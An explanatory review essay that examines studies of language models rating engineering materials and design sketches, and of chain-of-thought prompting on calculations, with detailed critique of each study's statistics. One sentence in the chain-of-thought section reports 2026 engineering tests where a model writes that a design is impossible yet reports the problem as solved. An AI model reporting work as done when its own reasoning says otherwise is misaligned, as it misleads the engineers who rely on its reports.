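The three models in the 2024 study differed in maker, training and temperature as well as size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. In 2025, Ying and colleagues put the same questions to six models from one family, Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They reused the four earlier prompts and added an agent that can search Wikipedia before scoring. Model size had little effect on how closely the scores matched the experts'. The agent ranked second of the five approaches on z-score and last on mean absolute error.

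The Qwen 2.5 models date from 2024 and are not reasoning models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) classes the 1.5B and 3B versions as "edge-side" models, meaning they are small enough for phones and similar devices.

### How the search agent works

An agent here is a language model connected to software that carries out commands the model writes. This one follows the pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The model writes a thought, which is a sentence or two of reasoning, and then an action, such as a search. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there with another thought, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer.

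For the steel helmet, the model might write that it needs to know how heavy steel is, then write a line of Python code that searches Wikipedia for "properties of steel". The software returns summaries of the top articles. The model might then search for what a sports helmet requires, and finally submit a score of 4. As in chain-of-thought prompting, the score depends on the text before it, but some of that text now comes from Wikipedia.

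Ying and colleagues describe the agent as zero-shot, although its instructions included examples of searches for other designs. The models copied these examples closely, and most of their searches fell into three groups around them. The agent therefore differs from the plain zero-shot prompt in its examples and written reasoning as well as its access to Wikipedia. Running it with the same instructions but no search tool would show how much the searches contribute.

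Earlier results gave mixed reasons to expect an improvement. With Google's 540B-parameter PaLM model, Yao and colleagues found that ReAct checked factual claims more accurately than chain-of-thought prompting (60.9% against 56.3%) but did slightly worse on questions that require facts from several articles (27.4% against 29.4%). Of the failures on those questions that they examined by hand, 23% involved a search that returned nothing useful. With the 8B and 62B versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods until the researchers trained the models on 3,000 examples of it. Qwen 2.5 models are much more capable than PaLM models of similar size, but they too had to learn the ReAct loop from the prompt.

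Wikipedia also contains the answers to those tasks, whereas no article gives the suitability of steel for an unspecified helmet. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* tested agents in four areas of chemistry and materials science, and found that success depended much more on how well the tools fitted the task than on whether the agent used ReAct. Wikipedia seems a poor fit for rating materials. In an example from Ying and colleagues, the agent rated composites for a lightweight spacecraft component, and some of its search results were repeated or irrelevant. It considered weight and strength but neglected heat and resistance to the environment.

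### Strategy against size

To separate the effects of strategy and size, Ying and colleagues fitted a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of several factors that best predicts a result. In outline, the model is

MAE = a + b × S + Σ cₖ × Pₖ + Σ dₖ × S × Pₖ

where S is the number of parameters, and Pₖ is 1 for answers obtained with prompt k and 0 otherwise. The sums run over the four prompts. The agent has no term of its own, because it is the baseline, so each cₖ compares a prompt with the agent. The dₖ terms allow size to matter more for some prompts than for others. A second regression predicts the z-score in the same way.

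All four prompts had a significantly lower MAE than the agent, with the largest reduction for zero-shot. On z-score, zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting were significantly worse than the agent, while joint prompting was slightly but not significantly better. Neither model size nor its interaction with the prompt had a significant effect on either measure. Joint prompting with the 72B model had the lowest MAE, but the 3B model came close with either zero-shot or joint prompting. The 1.5B agent had the highest MAE.

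The regression by Ying and colleagues supports the claim that using the agent matters more than model size, which is narrower than their conclusion that prompting matters more than size. Every coefficient is a comparison with the agent, so none tests whether few-shot prompting, for example, differs from zero-shot. Without the agent, the remaining differences might be as small as those in the 2024 study.

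The absence of a size effect is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers left the 14B model out of most analyses, leaving five sizes. The 72B model is so much larger than the others that it accounts for two thirds of the squared variation in parameter count, so the fitted slope mostly reflects the difference between it and the rest. The average z-score was lowest for the 7B model and highest for the 1.5B and 72B models, and a straight line fitted to a U-shape like this can be almost flat even when scores vary with size.

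MAE would show little of a better model's advantage on these ratings, because a constant answer of 5 would score almost as well as the best prompts did in 2024. A 3B model that answers near the middle of the scale could match a 72B model with far more knowledge of materials. Rank correlation with the experts' ratings would better test whether size helps, but the study does not report it.

### Why the agent did well on one measure and badly on the other

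Suppose again that three experts give a helmet 2, 5 and 8. A model that always answers 6 is 1 point too high on average, and its MAE is 2.33. An agent that answers 1 half the time and 9 the other half has no bias, because its errors cancel, but its MAE is 4. The agent therefore does better on z-score but much worse on MAE. Ying and colleagues explain their results the same way, saying that the agent's scores were often far from the experts' but not consistently above or below them.

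The 7B results suggest how this cancelling may have happened. At this size, the agent generally rated materials higher than the plain prompts did, yet its mean z-score was among the lowest in the study. This could happen if most of its scores were high but a minority were very low. The zeros that MechGPT gave under joint prompting in 2024 similarly lowered its average.

The definition of the z-score matters here too. Because Ying and colleagues define it per material and not per design, the z-score for a material, averaged over the sixteen designs, is

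mean z = (model's mean score for the material − experts' mean for it) / experts' standard deviation for it

This formula uses only the model's average score for the material, so shuffling the agent's sixteen titanium scores among the helmet, the spatula handle and the other designs would not change the mean z-score. The agent's second place therefore shows that it overrated materials less on average, but not whether it gave high scores to the right designs.

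Grandi and colleagues computed the z-score per question, so such a shuffle would change their mean z-score, but only to the extent that the experts' standard deviation varies between designs. Their mean is therefore also a weak test. The two definitions also put z-scores on different scales, because the experts' standard deviation is larger across all designs (around 3) than for a single question (perhaps 2.2). An overestimate of one point would give a z-score of about 0.33 under the 2025 definition and up to 0.45 under the 2024 one, so a lower z-score in the later study is not necessarily an improvement.

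### Whether the agent's spread follows the experts

Pooled over all the questions, the agent's scores varied more than the experts', and the scores from the plain prompts varied less. Ying and colleagues suggest that agents capture the variability of expert decisions better, but random answers would also vary about as much as the experts' do. To capture that variability, the agent would have to score high on the same questions as the experts. The paper does not report whether it does, although the MAE results give some indirect evidence.

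The argument is easiest with squared errors. Let m be the model's score on a question, e an expert's score, and μ the experts' average on that question. Then, over all questions,

average of (m − e)² = bias² + var(m) + var(μ) − 2 × cov(m, μ) + D

where var is the variance across questions, cov is the covariance, which measures how far m and μ rise and fall together, and D is the experts' average variance within a question. Extra spread increases var(m), which makes the error larger. It pays off only if the covariance rises by more than half as much.

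Suppose the standard deviation across questions is 2.5 for a plain prompt, 3.4 for the agent and 2 for the experts' averages. If the plain scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts' averages, the agent's scores would need a correlation of about 0.76 to match the plain prompt's squared error, leaving bias aside. That would be a large improvement in judging which materials suit which designs. The agent's MAE was higher than every plain prompt's, even though its bias was smaller than most of theirs. MAE is not squared error, but it involves the same trade-off between spread and correlation, so most of the agent's extra spread probably did not follow the experts' ratings.

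Some of the agent's error may be chance variation that would differ if the agent ran again. The rest may be stable error, where the same unhelpful article leads to the same poor score every time. Averaging several runs would reduce only the chance variation. Ying and colleagues noticed slight differences in scores between runs, both for the agent and for the plain prompts, but they analysed only one run per method and so could not measure these differences. Their code and data are public, so other researchers could ask each question several times and correlate the agent's average scores with the experts'.

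### Missing answers and second chances

The agent did not always produce a usable score. Ying and colleagues dropped an answer if it was never properly submitted, if the agent's last step ended in an error, or if the score was outside 0 to 10. The percentages they report match whole numbers out of 144 questions, and the last column gives those numbers.

| Model | Agent answers dropped | Answers left out of 144 |
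|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9% | 134 |
| 3B | 0% | 144 |
| 7B | 0% | 144 |
| 14B | 94.4% | 8 |
| 32B | 3.5% | 139 |
| 72B | 34.7% | 94 |

The 14B model often added a justification to its final answer when the instructions allowed only a whole number. This formatting error doesn't show that the model is worse at judging materials. The cause is unclear. Asking for written reasoning may have contributed, since *When Thinking Fails* tested more than twenty models and found that this can make them follow instructions less accurately. But the 7B model went through the same loop without losing any answers.

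The loss of 50 answers from the 72B agent is a more serious problem for the comparison because the researchers kept its results. If the agent tended to fail on particular designs or materials, its averages come from an easier or harder set of questions than the averages for the plain prompts. For example, if its MAE was 3.5 on the 94 questions it answered and would have been 5 on the other 50, its MAE on the full set would be 4.0. Scoring every strategy on the same 94 questions would remove the mismatch but would not show how the agent would have done on the rest.

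These losses remained even though the program reran failed questions up to five times, which it did only for the agent. A single attempt by the 72B agent must therefore have failed to give a usable answer more often than the table suggests, unless the same 50 questions failed every time and the others never did. If every question was equally likely to fail, each attempt must have failed about 84% of the time for 34.7% of questions to fail six times in a row. The true failure rate for a first attempt lies between 35% and 84%.

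The comparison between the agent and the plain prompts is fairest for the 3B and 7B models, because they lost no results. For the 72B model, the study provides better evidence about reliability than about accuracy.

### A repeat with reasoning models

Ying, Grandi and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to reasoning models in *Aligning Agents With Experts in Material Selection*. They found that reasoning used more tokens but may narrow the differences between model sizes and between prompts. Narrower differences between prompts are plausible, since a reasoning model has less to gain from being asked to reason. Joint prompting came closer to the experts than it had with the earlier models, while the agent did worse.

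Joint prompting has now done well in all three studies, but they are not independent because they share one survey and several researchers. The agent's decline suggests that a lack of reasoning was not its main problem in 2025. Either a poor choice of search tool or difficulty following the agent's format would fit both results.

Nobody appears to have published answers to these 144 questions from the leading models of late 2026. The nearest test is *FrontierMat* (2026), which asks GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other models to make decisions from materials research. A model chooses from a list of options and gets full marks only for the exact correct set, so the test doesn't measure agreement with experts who disagree among themselves. Jain and colleagues put the experts' ratings online in 2024, so models trained since then may have seen them, and any new run of the helmet questions would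 have to account for this.

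## Rating design sketches with nine expert-scored examples

In the 2024 material study, two worked examples in the prompt did not bring the models closer to the experts. *AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2025) had more success with nine expert-scored examples when it tested models on rating early product sketches for creativity and three other qualities. The examples reduced the mean absolute error (MAE) for creativity from 2.04 to 1.49 points on a scale from 1 to 6, and a stronger model later reduced it to 1.29. Almost all of the improvement came from lowering scores that had been too high. The models became only slightly better at telling creative sketches from uncreative ones.

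In 2026, Edwards and colleagues prepared an expanded version for the *Journal of Mechanical Design*, with another AI judge and a second set of sketches. They conclude that the best AI judges agree with an expert almost as closely as two experts agree with each other, and sometimes more closely. The evidence for this is good for uniqueness and weak for creativity, and for usefulness it points the other way.

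### The sketches and the judges

The first set contains 934 sketches of milk frothers with handwritten notes. Two experts and three novices rated each sketch from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The experts had a graduate degree or had taken graduate courses in a field related to engineering design. The novices had trained on sketches that experts picked as clear examples of, for instance, high or low creativity. The second set contains 143 sketches of smartphone holders, which three experts rated for uniqueness and "technical goodness", meaning how well the design suits 3D printing.

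The AI judges are vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. GPT-4o first copied out the notes on every sketch to provide the text descriptions.

| AI judge | Model | Scored examples | What it receives about the sketch to be rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | GPT-4o | none | image |
| Text | GPT-4o | nine | description |
| Text and image | GPT-4o | nine | description and image |
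| o1 | OpenAI o1, a reasoning model | nine | description and image |
| o3 | OpenAI o3, a reasoning model | nine | description and image |

Each example consists of a description and a score, without an image. All three models are several generations old as of December 2026.

This design does not isolate the effect of the examples. The judge without examples received only the image and the text judge received only the description, so they differed in input as well as in examples. No judge received both the description and the image without examples, and neither reasoning model ran without examples. Every judge also had to describe the sketch and justify a rating before giving the number, so even the judge without examples used a form of chain-of-thought prompting, and the study has no condition in which a model answers with only a number.

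### Lower scores, but hardly better ranking

The table compares creativity scores with Expert 1's in the first of three runs, on about 875 sketches. Edwards and colleagues report bias as the expert's score minus the model's. The table reverses the sign, so a positive bias means the rater scored higher than Expert 1 on average. The standard deviation measures how much the difference between the two raters varies from sketch to sketch, and is calculated from the study's limits of agreement (the bias plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The version here penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

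| Rater compared with Expert 1 | MAE | Bias | Standard deviation of the differences | Rank correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.04 | +1.88 | 1.51 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Text | 1.49 | +1.02 | 1.54 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Text and image | 1.40 | +0.56 | 1.66 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| o1 | 1.37 | +0.91 | 1.45 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| o3 | 1.29 | +0.57 | 1.53 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Expert 2 | 1.26 | +0.20 | 1.61 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

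The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation in the table, so it shows how much each contributes to an improvement. It is 1.88² + 1.51², or about 5.8, for the judge without examples and about 3.4 for the text judge. The bias term fell by 2.5 and the standard deviation term rose slightly, so the lower bias accounts for the whole improvement. The same is true when o3 is compared with the judge without examples.

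Subtracting 2 from every score that GPT-4o gave without examples would have been a much simpler correction and would have worked as well. The bias would have been −0.12 and the average squared error about 2.3, an error lower than that of any other rater in the table, including Expert 2. A researcher would need only a few expert ratings to estimate how much to subtract. The rank correlation would stay at 0.11, so the corrected scores would still be nearly useless for picking out the most creative sketches.

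Uniqueness shows a similar pattern. In the first run of the 2025 version, the text judge had a bias of +0.35 relative to Expert 1 and an MAE of 1.10, compared with +1.33 and 1.58 for the judge without examples. The limits of agreement were equally wide for both. The rank correlation was already 0.43 without examples and rose to 0.48 with them.

GPT-4o without examples had little bias to correct on drawing quality, scoring 0.40 below Expert 1 and 0.27 above Expert 2. The judge with examples, text and image did worse, with an MAE against Expert 1 of 1.30, compared with 1.02 without examples. This is probably because a written description paired with a drawing-quality score gives almost no information about which drawings deserve high scores.

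These results suggest that the models mainly copied the general level of the example scores, as they may have done in the material study. Pairing the nine descriptions with the nine scores at random would test this, because the bias should fall just as much if the explanation is right.

### The number, choice and order of examples

The researchers chose nine examples after a pilot with 50 sketches, in which they tried 1, 5, 7, 9, 15 and 20. Nine gave the best results, and 15 or 20 brought no further improvement. Including an image of the target sketch helped, but including images of the examples did not. Edwards and colleagues describe these trials as a small-scale way to find a starting point, and the results support no more than that. If errors varied about as much in the pilot as in the main study, an MAE measured on 50 sketches would have a standard error of about 0.14, so a difference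 between seven and nine examples could easily be due to chance.

The nine examples were chosen so that both experts had given each sketch the same score and the scores were spread evenly over the scale. The even spread provides examples of sketches that scored 1 or 2, which matters for a model that scores too high. Requiring agreement removes examples that might reflect one expert's taste, but it also leaves out the sketches experts disagree on, so the prompt contains no sign of that disagreement.

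The agreement rule also raises the cost. The researchers estimate that an expert paid $200 an hour would charge $833 to rate 1,000 sketches at 15 seconds each, and that nine expert ratings followed by o1 would save 78% of that. But someone has to find nine sketches on which two experts agree. The spread of their differences suggests that they gave the same creativity score to about a quarter of the sketches, so finding nine matches would take at least 36 sketches rated twice. The saving would still be large after this added cost of about $60, which would be higher if matching scores at the ends of the scale are rare.

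For the milk frothers, the researchers drew a new set of nine examples for each run from 50 reserved sketches, so comparing the runs gives some idea of how much the choice of examples matters. These are the 2025 results for creativity against Expert 1, with the bias in brackets.

| AI judge | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.04 (+1.89) | 2.03 (+1.90) | 2.01 (+1.89) |
| Text | 1.48 (+1.02) | 1.46 (+0.66) | 1.46 (+0.87) |
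| Text and image | 1.40 (+0.56) | 1.51 (+1.09) | 1.51 (+1.09) |
| o1 | 1.37 (+0.91) | 1.40 (+0.95) | 1.47 (+1.10) |

Without examples, the bias hardly changed between runs, so chance variation has little effect on an average over this many sketches. With examples, it changed by up to half a point, most likely because of the choice of examples. Adding the target image lowered the MAE in the first run but raised it in the other two, so its apparent benefit is unreliable.

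Neither version of the study varied the order of the examples. Edwards and colleagues cite a survey by Luo and colleagues that lists order among the factors affecting few-shot prompting and suggests that later examples may have more influence. If so, a set that ends with a sketch scored 6 might produce higher ratings than the same set in reverse. Running each set in several random orders would test this for sketches.

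### What the nine tests can detect

Edwards and colleagues decide whether an AI judge is as good as an expert by counting how many of nine statistical tests it passes. Seven of the tests compare the judge's agreement with an expert to the agreement between the two experts, and the judge passes if its agreement is at most 20% worse. Using several measures is sound, but most of these tests become very easy to pass when the experts barely agree, as they did on creativity.

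A useful check is to randomly shuffle Expert 1's creativity scores among the sketches and compare them with the originals. The shuffled scores contain no information about any sketch. The last column of the table estimates whether they would pass, assuming the two experts' scores are about equally spread out.

| Test | What it compares | Pass mark for creativity | Would shuffled scores pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
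| Weighted kappa | agreement beyond chance | at least 0.19 | no |
| Intraclass correlation | much the same as kappa here | at least 0.19 | no |
| Rank correlation | order of the sketches | at least 0.17 | no |
| MAE | average error | at most 1.51 | yes (about 1.45) |
| Bias | average level | at most 0.24 either way | yes (0) |
| Limits of agreement | scatter of the differences | at most ±3.79 | yes (about ±3.6) |
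| Wilcoxon test | systematic difference in scores | no significant difference | yes |
| Equivalence test | average level | within 1 point | yes |
| Top-set overlap | choice of the best sketches | at least 0.46 | yes |

The shuffled scores would probably pass six tests. In the first run, o3 passed four against Expert 1 and seven against Expert 2.

The estimates for MAE and the limits of agreement follow from the weak correlation between the experts. If two sets of scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation r, the standard deviation of their differences is σ√(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.24, removing the correlation multiplies this by 1/√0.76, or 1.15, which is within the 20% allowance. For usefulness, the experts' kappa was about 0.59, so the factor would be about 1.6 and shuffled scores would fail both tests.

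The equivalence test is the one most closely tied to the claim of expert equivalence. An ordinary significance test asks whether two raters differ, and a study with too few sketches may find no difference simply because it lacks data. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, here 1 point, and then runs two one-sided tests (TOST). One tries to show that the true mean difference is above −1, and the other that it is below +1. Only if both succeed are the raters equivalent within the margin. With d for the observed mean difference, s for the standard deviation of the differences and n for the number of sketches, both of these must exceed about 1.65:

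(d + 1) / (s/√n) and (1 − d) / (s/√n)

With 875 sketches, s/√n is about 0.06, so almost any mean difference smaller than 0.9 passes. Trained Novice 3 scored 0.57 above Expert 1 on average, which makes the smaller of the two values about 7. The novice passed this test easily, although the novice's ratings did not indicate which sketches Expert 1 found creative (rank correlation −0.05, kappa −0.06). Novice 3 passed four of the nine tests against Expert 1, the same number as o3.

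The researchers justify the 1-point margin by noting that the experts' MAE averaged 1.08. But MAE measures how far apart two raters are on individual sketches, while the equivalence test compares their average scores. The experts' average creativity scores differed by only 0.20, a fifth of the margin.

Top-set overlap measures how much two raters agree on which sketches are best. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sketches in both top sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If two raters each pick ten sketches and have five in common, the similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. Edwards and colleagues calculate it for the top 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, plot the results, and take the area under the curve.

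This would suit a designer who wants a shortlist, but the area gives a lot of weight to large sets, which overlap even by chance. Two unrelated choices of 80% of the sketches have an expected similarity of about 0.67. The scale also has only six scores, and the method includes every tied sketch, so a nominal top 5% can contain far more than 5% of the sketches. Novice 1 had a rank correlation of −0.02 with Expert 1 but an area of 0.56, compared with 0.58 for the two experts and a pass mark of 0.46. Every rater passed this test for creativity. The similarity at a single small cutoff, such as the top 10%, would be more informative.

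The Wilcoxon test has the opposite problem, because with so many sketches it detects even very small systematic differences between two raters. The two experts differ significantly on creativity by this test, so Expert 2 would fail it.

In the 2025 version, the text judge passed eight of the nine tests for drawing quality against Expert 2 in the first run, without seeing any drawings. The notes may contain some clues, since a student who writes carefully may also draw carefully, and the rank correlation was 0.28. But the tests are too lenient if they can rate this judge as nearly expert on drawing quality.

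The number of tests passed is also a poor summary of the good results. For creativity, Edwards and colleagues highlight o3's MAE of 1.08 against Expert 2 because it is lower than the experts' 1.26. If the experts' scores roughly follow a bell curve, a judge that gave every sketch the expert's median score would have an MAE of about 1.05. The rank correlation of 0.26 between o3 and Expert 2 is better evidence, since a constant score cannot produce it. It is higher than the experts' 0.21, though both are low.

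Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026), in *TO-Agents*, also found matching averages without agreement on individual scores. They used topology optimisation, in which software works out where to place material in a part, and asked the model Gemma 3 27B to score the resulting shapes from 1 to 5 for tree-like branching. Four people scored the same shapes. For a cantilever beam, the model's average was 3.00 and the people's was 2.97, yet the kappa between them was −0.062, slightly worse than chance. Pairs of people had kappas between 0.22 and 0.32. The model gave 89% of its scores between 2 and 4, while the people gave 1s and 5s more often. Agreement was better for a phone stand but still modest, with a kappa of 0.138. An equivalence test on the mean would miss this disagreement, which is visible because Stewart and colleagues also counted exact matches.

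### Uniqueness, usefulness and the smartphone holders

The next table averages the number of tests passed over three runs and two reference experts, using the counts in the journal version.

| Quality | No examples | Text | Text and image | o1 | o3 | Best other human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity (frothers) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Uniqueness (frothers) | 2.0 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
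| Drawing quality (frothers) | 7.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Usefulness (frothers) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Uniqueness (phone holders) | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Technical goodness (phone holders) | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

The last column gives the best novice for the frothers and the third expert for the phone holders.

The uniqueness ratings for the frothers are the strongest support for expert equivalence. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.54 in the 2025 version, high enough that shuffled scores would fail most of the tests. Their rank correlation was also 0.54. In the first run, o1 had a kappa of 0.49 and a rank correlation of 0.52 with Expert 1. Two of the three novices did about as well, which suggests that people can learn to rate uniqueness consistently.

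The AI judges failed most tests on usefulness, the quality on which the experts agreed best. Edwards and colleagues suggest that experts may use specialised rules of thumb that a few examples do not convey. The test design is also partly responsible, because good agreement between experts makes the pass marks harder to reach. In the 2025 version, o1 agreed better with Expert 1 on usefulness (kappa 0.35) than on creativity (0.15), yet it passed fewer tests for usefulness in that run. Usefulness is the quality closest to the material ratings, since it also concerns whether a design would do its job.

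For ratings of the phone holders' uniqueness, the choice of reference expert mattered more than the prompt. On average, o3 passed 8.3 tests against Expert 2 and 3.3 against Expert 1. In the first run, its kappa with Expert 2 was 0.55. This was higher than the study's baseline of 0.42, the kappa between Experts 1 and 2, but lower than the 0.66 between Experts 2 and 3, which would have been a stricter baseline.

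The examples probably improved the ranking here as well. The rank correlation with Expert 1 was 0.30 without examples and between 0.34 and 0.43 with them. The direction of the bias is unclear because o3 scored below Expert 1 if the signs are read as they were for the frothers, but above Expert 1 according to the paper's text.

The number of tests passed could also vary widely between runs. On the uniqueness of the phone holders, o1 passed eight, four and one tests against Expert 2 in three runs that each used different examples. With only 134 sketches left for testing, three runs are too few to rank the judges reliably.

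### Whether reasoning models rate designs better

Edwards and colleagues conclude that the reasoning judges are the strongest, and suggest that prompts which encourage deliberation could improve agreement with experts. That suggestion does not follow from the experiment. Moving from GPT-4o to o1 or o3 changes the whole model, including its training data and ability to read images. All the prompts already asked for a justification, so the experiment compares models rather than prompts with and without reasoning.

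The advantage is also inconsistent. Given the same input, o1 did better than GPT-4o on all four qualities for the frothers. For the phone holders it did worse on both qualities, and on technical goodness it passed fewer tests than GPT-4o did with no examples. The newer o3 did best on technical goodness, but GPT-4o with text and image did better than o3 on uniqueness.

Tests of design rating without examples also give little support for a general advantage of reasoning models. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered professional graphic designs, for instance by moving an element or changing a font, then asked people whether the result had a particular flaw and used the majority answer as the answer key. GPT-4o matched it 70.3% of the time. Among the reasoning models, o3 matched it 71.1% of the time, o1 67.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro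 63.7%. All three did worse than GPT-4o at picking out the flawed region.

GPT-5 scored highest on both tasks, with 72.5% on the yes-or-no question. An and colleagues class it as a non-reasoning model, although OpenAI built it to reason before answering. If it reasoned in these tests, the study's best model was a reasoning model. The results still show that reasoning training does not guarantee better aesthetic judgement, but it may still have an effect.

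*How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) takes a more direct approach by collecting the written reasoning of three reasoning models as they rate sketches without examples, and sorting it into steps such as recognising the object and judging its originality. It also checks whether the models identify what a sketch depicts. Unlike a score alone, this can show whether a poor rating comes from poor judgement or from misidentifying the object, such as mistaking a milk frother for a whisk. The human scores also have a firmer basis than two experts' ratings, because they draw on about 50 trained raters and a statistical model that adjusts for each rater's severity.

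### Examples for reasoning models

Edwards and colleagues gave o1 and o3 the same nine examples as GPT-4o, although some advice at the time was to give reasoning models no examples. According to *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, worried that few-shot examples with written reasoning might harm such models. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises against few-shot prompting with R1 because it makes the model worse at complex tasks.

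R1's training may explain this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the model first on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to improve its reasoning. A model trained this way already has an effective way of working through a problem, and worked solutions in the prompt may lead it to imitate a less suitable one.

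*From Harm to Help* (2025) found such harm when it tested five open models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The prompts contained long worked solutions, chosen for their relevance to the question. The models did worse with these examples than without any. Some of the models had learned from R1's reasoning, in the same style as the examples, so an unfamiliar style cannot fully explain the result.

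Examples can nevertheless greatly help a reasoning model with ratings. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels. It was right 76.8% of the time without examples and 91.3% with thirty, and more than thirty brought no further gain. Thirty is well above the nine favoured in the sketch pilot, so nine is unlikely to be the best number for every rating task. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* also concludes that examples improve reasoning models and reduce overthinking.

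These findings may be compatible, because the examples provide different information. A worked mathematics problem shows a method, which a reasoning model may not need. A scored review or sketch shows how people distinguish a 3 from a 4, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it isn't in the prompt. On this view, reasoning models should benefit from scored examples without written reasoning, like those Edwards and colleagues used. One test would be to run o3 on the same sketches with no examples, with nine scored examples, and with nine scored examples that also explain each score.

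## Chain-of-thought on engineering calculations and hard science questions

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the error of all three models in the 2024 material study, but in mathematics it has raised some models' scores by more than 60 percentage points. It helps most on questions that involve calculation or formal logic, helps much less on others, and lowers accuracy on some tasks. Asking for written steps makes little difference to reasoning models, which work through steps anyway. Engineering tests from 2026 show that a model can write that a design is impossible and still report the problem as solved.

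### How written steps help

A model that answers immediately has to get from the question to the result without writing anything down. If it writes out the steps, each one only has to build on the previous result, so one long calculation becomes several short ones.

Kumar (2023), in *Geotechnical Parrot Tales (GPT)*, gives an example from soil classification. Engineers classify fine-grained soils by two water contents, both in percent. Above the liquid limit (LL) the soil flows, and below the plastic limit (PL) it crumbles instead of moulding. The difference, LL − PL, is the plasticity index (PI). Two comparisons then give the class:

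- If LL is below 50, the soil has low plasticity (L). Otherwise it has high plasticity (H).
- If PI is greater than 0.73 × (LL − 20), the soil is a clay (C). Otherwise it is a silt (M).

Kumar asked GPT-3.5 to classify a soil with a liquid limit (LL) of 30 and a plastic limit (PL) of 10. The model correctly calculated a plasticity index (PI) of 20, but it misclassified this as high plasticity and answered "CH or MH". Kumar then put a worked example before the question, for a soil with an LL of 60 and a PL of 50, which compared the LL with 50 and the PI with 0.73 × (LL − 20). This time the model wrote that the soil is L because 30 is below 50, and a clay because 20 is greater than 0.73 × (30 − 20) = 7.3. It correctly answered CL.

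This illustrates stepwise working well but is weak evidence that the steps caused the improvement. The failed reply also contained a written step, but it used the wrong rule. The worked example supplied the right rules, so it combined chain-of-thought with few-shot prompting and extra information. Giving the model the two rules without a solved example would show how much the rules contribute.

Kumar also illustrates the idea with a truck calculation, which is not a test of the model. An embankment needs 500 cubic metres of soil and each truck carries 25, so the job takes 20 trucks, plus two more for a 10% compaction loss. But 22 trucks bring 550 cubic metres, and if that soil shrinks by 10%, only 495 remain, so the job needs a 23rd truck. The answer of 22 is right only if the 10% refers to the finished volume. Writing out the steps makes this assumption easier to find but does not correct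 it, and the error would carry into any later step.

Errors can also accumulate. If a calculation has seven steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all seven right about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). Writing out the steps then helps only if the model would be right less often when answering directly.

### Where the gains are

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), using solved examples that included written reasoning. They suggested that it helps most when a task needs several steps of reasoning, the model is large, and making the model larger brings little improvement by itself. The gain was largest for Google's 540B PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the same year, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the instruction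 to "think step by step".

For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 conference papers from 2024 and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracing a path, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks the average gain was 0.7 points, from 56.1 to 56.8.

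Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets had similar results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain from chain-of-thought came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the reply. They found no feature that predicted when chain-of-thought would help on questions without mathematics.

To find out why chain-of-thought helps with calculation, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. The models first wrote a plan, which for mathematics problems was a short Python program. The answer then came in one of three ways: the model answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan in writing, or the researchers ran the program. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for little of the gain. Working through it in writing helped more, and running the program was usually best. Chain-of-thought therefore seems to work partly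 as a substitute for a calculator, so it is probably better to let the model use a calculator or solver when one is available.

However, a solver can't fix a bad plan. In one question, a count of 48 people is 20% too high. The true number is 48 / 1.2 = 40, but a program that computes 48 × 0.8 will return 38.4 without an error message. The truck calculation has the same weakness, because the arithmetic is easy once someone has decided what the percentage refers to.

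### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks where chain-of-thought makes models perform worse. They adapted six psychology experiments in which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. GPT-4o's results on four of the tasks are below.

| Task | Measure | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
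| Recognise strings that follow a hidden grammar | Accuracy | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Find the same person among five similar faces | Accuracy | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn ten labels, with exceptions to the obvious rule | Rounds needed | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Choose the best of four apartments, where one is clearly best | Accuracy | 80% | 87% |

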